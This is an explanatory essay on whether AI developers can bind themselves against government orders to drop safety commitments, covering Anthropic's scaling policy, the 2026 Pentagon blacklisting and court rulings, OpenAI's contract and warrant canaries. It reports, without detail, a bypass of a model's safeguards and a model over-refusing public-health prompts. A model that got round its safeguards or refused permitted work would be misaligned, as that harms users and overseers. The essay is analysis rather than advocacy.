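# Can AI developers bind themselves against government orders to override their safety commitments?

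## Safety commitments, government orders and what a precommitment device is

A safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to withhold, restrict or safeguard a model under stated conditions. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have published such promises. Governments buy from these companies, regulate them and can give them orders, so a government may be able to make a developer break a promise it fully means to keep. A precommitment device is an arrangement, made in advance, that makes breaking the promise harder, more damaging to the developer or more visible. Examples include trustees with power over a company's board and a statute that the company cannot waive. Whether such an arrangement can stop a determined government, or only make an override more difficult, depends on what the developer promised, what the government wants and who controls the arrangement.

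Most of these promises are voluntary, and companies keep them unevenly even without government pressure to break them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House obtained from 2023 onwards. They used 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can use to run or alter it), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that a company published no adequate evidence. Companies have decent reasons to keep security practices quiet, so the true record is probably better than the scores. But Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures carry no penalty for breach.

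### Two kinds of promise

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or hold a model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies published by December 2025. All twelve policies also provided for their own revision.

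A current example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models that cross it, the company promises to maintain or improve protections that include classifiers (automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers), continual testing for ways around them, and security controls. The protections also include access controls that allow trusted users to be exempted from the classifiers. A government agency that wanted the unfiltered model might therefore ask for an exemption, and Anthropic could perhaps grant it without breaking the policy.

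A usage restriction is a contract term or policy that bars customers from using a model in certain ways. Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over such restrictions in early 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "any lawful use", while Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

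The two kinds of promise expose a developer to the state in different ways. A threshold concerns what a model can do, whoever is using it, and the developer can honour it without any customer's agreement. A usage restriction concerns what a customer does with the model, and when that customer is a government, the party that wants the promise broken can also decide whether to sign or cancel the developer's contract.

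### What Anthropic's policy provides for government orders

Anthropic's promise about thresholds used to be firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to release a model past a threshold only after it had implemented the required safeguards and reassessed the model.

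Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, dropped the general pledge. The stated reason is a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could dramatically accelerate AI research itself) and has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good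 as theirs. In April Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which expresses an attitude more than a commitment.

Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a clause on government orders. In neither does Anthropic promise to refuse an order to remove a safeguard, to contest it in court or to announce it. The policy mentions states mostly as attackers, which is a different problem from an official with a lawful order. Anthropic worries that teams "backed by top-tier states" might steal weights or misuse products.

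Some provisions would bear on a government order indirectly. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months describing the protections in place and any noteworthy departures from those described before. If a government made the company switch off a classifier, the change should appear in the next report. But Anthropic reserves the right to redact material to comply with "national security restrictions", and the outside reviewers it sometimes engages would not see anything the law forbids it to share. Since July, Anthropic has promised to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly, so readers might at least notice that something had been removed. At least 200 employees are to receive the unredacted report, but that promise probably could not override a valid secrecy order.

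Anthropic could get around the policy more simply, and without secrecy, by amending it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, can propose changes, and the board can approve them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect. A company that had decided to obey an order could therefore amend its promise and comply the same day without formally breaking it.

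### What a government can ask for

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that state control of AI companies is often discussed as a question of nationalisation, which hides the more precise questions of who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access, and who has the final decision. That seems right, and for testing precommitment devices it also helps to sort demands by what the government needs from the company.

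- Supply the existing model on new terms. The government needs consent and continued service. No engineer has to touch the model; the company deletes a clause from a contract and goes on serving the customer.
- Alter or retrain the model, for instance so that it stops refusing certain requests. This takes skilled labour, possibly weeks of it, from people who may object or resign.
- Hand over the weights. The government needs one transfer of files. Afterwards it can run or modify the model with its own staff, and the company's contract terms and filters bind it only as far as it chooses.
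- Stop or limit a release. The government needs the company to refrain from something, which is easy to do and fairly easy to check.

The demand to stop a release usually pushes in the same direction as a safety commitment. It is still on the list because it tests who has the final say over a model, and because a government could use the same power to hold back a release that a developer considers the safer course. In 2026, for example, the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, saying that someone had found a way to bypass its safeguards. The Cairo Review reports that officials gave no specifics, that Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions, and that nobody could point to a settled rule about who had the authority to decide.

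Government demands can also be divided into state compulsion, which is backed by a legal penalty, and pressure, such as a threat to withdraw business or blacklist a firm. In the United States, the law usually suggested as a means of compulsion is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private production for national defence. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report safety-test results. Anthropic faced pressure when the president cancelled its contract and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from covered defence procurement. A company under pressure may lawfully refuse and take the loss, which can be enormous. Refusing a compulsory order is an offence unless a court sets the order aside, and directors who would forgo revenue may be less willing to defy the law.

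Finally, a demand can be open, secret or partly secret. A gag order is a legal ban on revealing that a government demand has arrived. In the Fable 5 case, the public knew of the restriction, but much of the reasoning behind it stayed classified or disputed. Secrecy matters for any device that relies on outsiders reacting, because they can only react to what they know.

### Binding oneself, from Schelling to Ulysses

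The theory behind precommitment starts with bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked why one side gets the better terms when many different deals would leave both sides better off than no deal. He answered that the advantage can go to whoever manages to give up the freedom to concede. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", a line he later quoted in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*.

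A car sale shows how a precommitment device works. Suppose a car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and the seller would accept anything above $6,000, so both would gain from any price in between. The buyer then signs an enforceable agreement to forfeit $5,000 to a third person if he pays more than $6,100. At a price of $7,000, the car would now cost him $12,000 in all, so the seller knows he will refuse. She can only sell for $6,100 or less, or keep the car. If she sells at $6,100, the buyer gains $3,900 because he limited his own ability to pay more.

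The trick works only if the seller can see the commitment and the buyer cannot get out of it. The seller must also be unable to cancel the side agreement herself, a condition so obvious in an ordinary sale that nobody states it.

A government often can. Let D be the loss that a device adds if the company complies, H the loss that the company would suffer from complying anyway (departing staff, damaged reputation, the harm it fears from the model), and R the cost of refusing. A company that weighs only these costs refuses when

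D + H > R.

A state may be able to change both D and R, whereas the seller in the car sale can change neither of the corresponding amounts. The state can reduce D to zero by passing a law that voids the side agreement or excuses the company from liability under it, and it can raise R with fines, prosecution or the loss of contracts. It may therefore be able to cancel or outweigh any penalty the company arranges for giving in.

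Some precommitment devices aim to make compliance impossible, which is often called burning bridges. An AI developer has trouble doing this with its model weights because it needs them every day to serve customers. If it gives them to someone else for safekeeping, the commitment depends on whether the government can compel the custodian to comply.

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. The philosopher Jon Elster, who made the story a standard image of self-binding, notes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. The rope held because the people who could have untied it couldn't hear the Sirens. A government is harder to guard against because it can give orders to the crew, whereas the Sirens could only sing.

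Elster's account also shows that people usually bind themselves against their own later selves. *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of the book, explains that they restrict their choices to guard against passion, changes in what they want, and the tendency to abandon a plan when the time comes to act. AI developers face a similar threat from competition and the pursuit of profit, and much of the early enthusiasm for their safety policies had to do with it. Someone at Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", although Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. A device that keeps managers from giving in to commercial pressure may do nothing against a state, because trustees who would never abandon a commitment for money might still obey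 a court.

Despite this weakness, a rule can sometimes hold against a government, because "the government" is several bodies with different powers. An executive agency cannot repeal a statute, and a legislature does not decide lawsuits. Elster takes up the idea in the second chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, where he quotes Spinoza on the kings of Persia, whose subjects worshipped them as gods but who could not repeal established laws. By then he had come to doubt that constitutions are mainly acts of self-restraint. In the book's opening pages, he credits this change largely to a friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that political actors want to tie other people's hands and never their own. Elster thinks the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. If so, a developer's best protection against an order from the executive may be a rule that someone else has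 imposed on the executive, rather than the developer's own promises.

### Four questions for every device

Elster lists several ways people bind themselves: removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, or avoiding learning that it exists. Deliberate ignorance does little for a company that has just received an order. Elster's list omits publicity because it works through other people's reactions, but it is central to several of the devices that developers have adopted or considered. Adapting the list to government demands gives four questions.

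1. Does the device remove the company's power to comply? If nobody at the company can produce what the government wants, threats against the company achieve nothing. The government must then go after whoever does have the power, or do without.
2. Does it make compliance unlawful? A legal prohibition gives the company an argument in court as well as a reason to refuse. Its strength depends on whether the body making the demand can also change, suspend or override the prohibition.
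3. Does it reveal the demand? Disclosure leaves the company fully able to comply. It lets courts, legislators, employees and voters respond, and so imposes what political scientists call audience costs, the political price that leaders pay before a watching public.
4. Does it only add cost, in money, time or trouble? Then everything depends on how much the government wants the thing.

A precommitment device may meet more than one of these criteria, and which ones it meets can depend on what the government demands. For example, an arrangement that keeps a model's weights out of a government's hands could still leave the government free to insist on new contract terms for a model the company already supplies.

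Success also needs a strict definition, because almost any device can be said to work if a lawsuit or bad headlines are enough. A commitment survives a demand only if the government does not get what it demanded from that company. An injunction that lapses after four months has only delayed the demand. If an order takes effect despite furious criticism, the commitment has failed. If the government gives up and buys the same service from a rival, the commitment has survived, though the public may be no safer.

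A determined demand is one from a government that will accept litigation, publicity and delay to get what it wants, so by definition a device that produces only those things cannot defeat it. Such a device may still defeat a half-hearted demand, and officials may drop many demands once they become troublesome. To defeat a determined demand, a device has to leave the company unable to comply, give it a legal ground for refusing that the government cannot remove, or threaten another kind of loss, such as the departure of engineers without whom the model is of little use.

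## The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic over usage limits

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, so the government blacklisted the company and turned to other suppliers. The dispute is probably the clearest case so far of a government trying to make a developer drop a safety commitment. But it concerned only usage restrictions, not capability thresholds, and the government did not compel Anthropic to lift them.

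Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two resulting lawsuits, set out most of the facts in her 27 August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). A judge can grant summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial, only when the facts that matter are not in genuine dispute, so neither side contested most of the events in her account.

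### Limits that existed only in the contract

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

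Judge Lin's order describes this policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Once a Claude model is running in a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving it.

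If an official had used Claude to search through Americans' phone records, Anthropic would probably not have known unless somebody told it. The restriction depended on the customer's own staff and lawyers choosing to respect it. The Pentagon still spent months trying to remove it, presumably because the clause could constrain officials and contractors even if Anthropic couldn't police it. They generally follow the contracts they sign, and openly breaking one invites lawsuits and awkward questions from Congress.

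### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Lin's order shows that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave partly technical reasons in his emails. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI had capabilities existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would leave a gap. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

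One part of the talks strengthened the Pentagon's argument. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for permission to depart from one of the two restrictions. Michael presented this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policies, and an offer to allow exceptions is milder than a flat ban. Still, a military planner would understandably dislike an arrangement in which an urgent exception depends on an executive answering the phone.

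On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, extended the demand to every contract through which the department buys AI services. His memorandum on AI strategy instructed officials to include "any lawful use" language in all of them. Anthropic was then asking for an exemption from a published rule, which must have been harder for Pentagon negotiators to grant than a special clause.

Suspicion also grew because an Anthropic executive had apparently questioned Claude's use in a particular operation while talking to a software supplier. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the court press articles identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Nobody has established whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told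 the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude.

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

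These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as too dangerous to buy from and the other as too valuable to do without. Judge Lin later took the contradiction as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. It probably didn't reassure Anthropic much at the time, because the government could have tried to carry out either threat.

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also ordered every contractor, supplier and partner of the military to stop doing any business with Anthropic, including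 business unrelated to defence.

In his announcement, Trump did threaten to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply, with civil and criminal consequences, if it did not help during the phase-out. But he made this threat to keep the existing service running while the government found a replacement, and did not tie it to removing the two restrictions.

Hegseth signed formal designations under two separate procurement statutes on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the two sides evidently did not reach an agreement. According to Judge Lin's order, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, including 50 to 100% of its revenue from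 defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers.

Anthropic did not give way, so strictly speaking its commitment survived. But once the Pentagon has replaced Claude with a rival's product, Anthropic's two clauses do not affect how the Pentagon conducts surveillance or builds weapons.

### The order that the Pentagon threatened

The Defense Production Act would have worked differently. Its priority power lets the president require a company to accept a national defence order that it is capable of filling, and to fill it ahead of other business. Its allocation power lets him direct how materials, services and facilities are distributed. In April 2020, for example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to ban exports of masks and other protective equipment without its approval.

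Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, but the prospect of a criminal conviction for its executives would not. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, after which continued refusal would be contempt. (The Act shields companies that comply from some legal liability, too, which bears on safety duties set by statute.)

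If the Pentagon had placed a priority order for Claude Gov without the usage restrictions, Anthropic would have had to accept it unless an exception applied. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could have argued that the two restrictions were established terms, since they had applied to all of its Pentagon work, and that it had never offered the military an unrestricted Claude. The Pentagon could have replied that terms of sale are things like price and delivery, and that a supplier cannot use them to control what the armed forces do with a product. Neither argument looks frivolous. The government did not issue the order, so no court had to choose between them.

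Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, distinguishes between two demands the government might have made under the Act. It could have ordered Anthropic to supply its existing model without the contract terms, or to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain requests. The government has a stronger case for the first order, because it would be asking for a product that already exists. An order to retrain would require Anthropic to design something it does not make and thinks dangerous. It would also raise a free-speech objection, on the theory that decisions about how a model should respond are a form of expression.

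By Judge Lin's account, the two restrictions were contract terms, so they fell on the side of this line where the government is stronger. An order to drop them would have given the Pentagon what it was asking for. A restriction that exists only in a contract is weak because the developer can't enforce it against a customer that ignores it, and the government can demand its removal without requiring new work from the developer.

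Removing the terms would not necessarily have made Claude do everything the Pentagon wanted, because training also shapes which requests a model refuses. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If Claude Gov had refused military tasks after the terms were removed, the Pentagon would have had to ask for retraining after all.

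Judge Lin's account, which runs to late August, describes the threat to use the Act but no order under it. Any similar threat after September 2026 depends on Congress extending the Act's main powers, which were due to lapse at the end of that month.

#### Apple and the FBI

The best-known American fight over compelled engineering also ended without an answer. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. The phone could be set to erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the operating system that would remove this protection and let investigators try passcodes quickly. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

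Apple refused and asked the judge to withdraw the order. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. Apple argued that the law did not authorize this order, and that making engineers write code against the company's convictions amounted to compelled speech. In a separate drug case in New York, another magistrate judge rejected a similar request. The California judge never ruled on Apple's objections. In March, the day before the hearing, the government announced that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case.

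The FBI's demand to Apple resembles an order to retrain a model, because skilled people would have had to build something new that their employer considered harmful. But the legal basis was different, so Apple's arguments would only partly carry over. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which does not specifically authorise or forbid such a demand, whereas the Defense Production Act explicitly authorises the president to make companies accept orders.

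In both cases, the government also had an alternative to compelling the company, which seems more important than the legal details. The FBI found an outside party to unlock the phone, and the Pentagon had other AI suppliers, so the government could avoid testing how far its powers of compulsion went. A developer whose model had no good substitute would in one sense have more bargaining power, but the government would also have much more reason to compel it.

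### Two rulings on two statutes

Anthropic sued over the blacklisting in two courts on 9 March. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains why it needed both. One designation rested on 10 U.S.C. 3252, a defence procurement statute, and Anthropic challenged it in the California trial court together with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The other rested on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress requires challenges under that law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The D.C. Circuit was therefore not reviewing Judge Lin's ruling, and both rulings can stand.

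On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The Pentagon could therefore go on excluding Anthropic under section 4713 while the case ran.

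#### Judge Lin's ruling

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In her order of 27 August, Judge Lin read this as aimed at covert acts. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms openly and had done nothing covert, and she thought stubbornness did not make a supplier an adversary.

By the time of the ruling, the government had also narrowed its factual case against Anthropic. Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government no longer defended the claim that Anthropic had any way to do this, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It still claimed that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular as a supplier.

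Judge Lin also held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking in public. A company making such a claim must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Here it argued that it would have made the designation because Anthropic refused to accept the contract term, even if the company had kept quiet.

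She didn't believe that officials genuinely feared Anthropic might sabotage its own software. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and the private negotiations had been polite. Officials first raised the possibility of a designation after the dispute reached the newspapers. When Trump and Hegseth announced the measures, they attacked Anthropic's arrogance, ideology and rhetoric. She also pointed out that officials kept negotiating afterwards and in April discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

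Anthropic won on most of its other claims too. The judge found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a security risk. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for ordering military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. But both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would have left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude because of the restrictions.

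#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the majority's reading of section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a covered product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas held that "manipulate" does not imply bad intent, and that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it not to do certain things. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the statute turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

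The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Anthropic had argued that the Pentagon could have ended the contract without applying the damaging label. Katsas thought ending it for the same stated security reasons would have hurt the company's reputation just as much, and he noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had since risen above $900 billion. The majority held that the Pentagon could break with Anthropic entirely rather than slowly review each system that used Claude, and that because it had a legitimate need to act fast, a chance to object afterwards satisfied the Constitution.

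On retaliation, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. It noted that the department had tolerated the company's advocacy on AI safety for years and had kept seeking a deal after Anthropic published articles calling for limits.

Henderson would have used the surrounding words to read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading lets the government designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith. She had already told Anthropic's lawyer at the May hearing, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", as reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). At the same hearing, Katsas and Rao were more concerned about unpredictability. Rao called the technology "a fundamental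 black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
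| Notice before designation | Needed, as nothing was urgent | Not needed, as the Pentagon had to act fast |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about section 3252, and the rulings are compatible on what the two statutes mean, but they disagree about why the government acted. If Judge Lin is right, the Constitution gives a developer some protection when it campaigns publicly for its restrictions. On the majority's account, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for the refusal itself, and the Constitution did not prevent it from doing so. Neither ruling gives a supplier a right to keep its usage restrictions in a government contract.

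For now, the Pentagon can ban Claude from its own systems and from the work that contractors do for it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not extend the ban to the rest of the federal government or revive Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, which Judge Lin held unlawful.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, its petition argues that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the petition also accuses Hegseth of bypassing the statute's requirements for notice and response. The majority had treated procedural failings as harmless, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first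 would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, telling the full court that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent gives the full court an alternative it could adopt.

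### When a trained refusal counts as a risk

The majority's treatment of training may matter more than the outcome for one contract. Katsas wrote that Anthropic, by its own admission, "encodes restrictions into Claude that prevent the model from performing tasks". He added that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would use Claude's design to block national security work that the Pentagon considered authorised. RedState reports that he also called such manipulation a "certainty", given the company's restrictions.

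The two judges were largely describing different things, so this conflicts less than it seems to with Judge Lin's finding that the limits were purely contractual. The usage policy banned mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not enforce the ban in Pentagon systems. Anthropic also trains each version of Claude to behave in certain ways, and a future version might refuse tasks that the present one performs. Judge Lin thought the Pentagon could manage this risk because it tests each new model and decides when to install it. The majority allowed Hegseth to avoid the risk altogether by removing the supplier.

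The majority's reading would apply to a safety commitment tied to a capability threshold. If a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, the company might train it to refuse questions about enhancing pathogens, including questions from a military laboratory doing defensive research. On the majority's reading, that refusal would manipulate the product's function, and a good reason for it would be no defence. The refusal would not be illegal, and before excluding the company, the Pentagon would still have to find that doing so was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But the company could no longer rely on the argument that a published safeguard is not sabotage, which ought to be its best one.

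The reading also covers much more than AI safety. A legal analysis in the National Law Review suggests that it could reach a software company that can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. If ordinary commercial features qualify, the definition no longer separates dangerous suppliers from safe ones, and much depends on whom officials choose to designate.

Developers still have reason to build restrictions into their models rather than rely on contracts alone. Anthropic's two restrictions were contractual, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company anyway. A restriction built into the model keeps working even if the customer ignores the contract. A government without the model's weights would need the developer's engineers to remove it, and an order compelling them to retrain the model would have a weaker legal basis than an order to delete a contract clause. The D.C. Circuit's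 ruling makes such restrictions riskier for a company that wants defence business, but it does not give the government a way to remove them.

### The terms that OpenAI accepted

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal. By OpenAI's published account, the contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, the phrase Anthropic had rejected. The contract also limits domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but these limits largely refer to existing law and Pentagon policy. For instance, the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. In early March, OpenAI added a more explicit ban on intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

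Anthropic's restrictions would have applied even to lawful uses, and they existed because lawful uses can still be unsafe. OpenAI's contract mostly commits the Pentagon to rules that already bind it. In partial response to this criticism, OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its own policy. If so, the limits are firmer than they first appear, although government lawyers would still be the first to decide what the rules permit.

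OpenAI's terms look easier to enforce than Anthropic's did. OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, it keeps control of its safety systems, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. Anthropic had no such means of noticing or stopping a forbidden use of Claude Gov. The practical effect of OpenAI's arrangement is disputed. Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press and is described in Judge Lin's order. His opinion needs some discounting because he was a competitor who had just lost the business, but outsiders cannot check either company's claims.

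The D.C. Circuit majority's definition seems to cover OpenAI's safety systems too, since they can also stop a model from performing a task. The Pentagon agreed to them anyway, which suggests it could accept technical controls run by a supplier as long as the supplier did not claim a contractual right to forbid lawful uses. The arrangement may last only while the two sides agree on what those controls should block. If OpenAI's filters blocked a task that the Pentagon considered lawful, OpenAI would have to adjust or defend them, and the government could threaten it with the same designation it used against Anthropic.

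## Warrant canaries

Anthropic was free to talk about the Pentagon's demands, so the public could follow most of the dispute. If a government attached a gag order to its demand, hardly anyone outside the company would know about it. Companies use warrant canaries to try to get around such gag orders. A company regularly publishes a statement that it has received no secret order of a given kind. If one arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer that it may have received an order. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground, which fell ill from carbon monoxide before the miners did.

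### How a canary works

The first canaries were paper signs in libraries. According to Just Security's *Twitter’s First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question*, librarians put up notices saying that the FBI had not visited and advising visitors to watch for the notice's removal. By 2010 the cloud-storage company rsync.net had an online version. *What is a warrant canary?*, a guide by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, quotes its opening words: "No warrants have ever been served to rsync.net".

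A well-designed online canary has a date, a publication schedule and a digital signature. The date and schedule let readers notice when a statement is overdue. The signature, which the company makes with a private cryptographic key, shows that the statement did not come from an intruder who had taken over the website. Some publishers also include the day's headlines to show that they did not write and sign the statement months earlier. These features do not show that the signer was honest or was free to refuse to sign.

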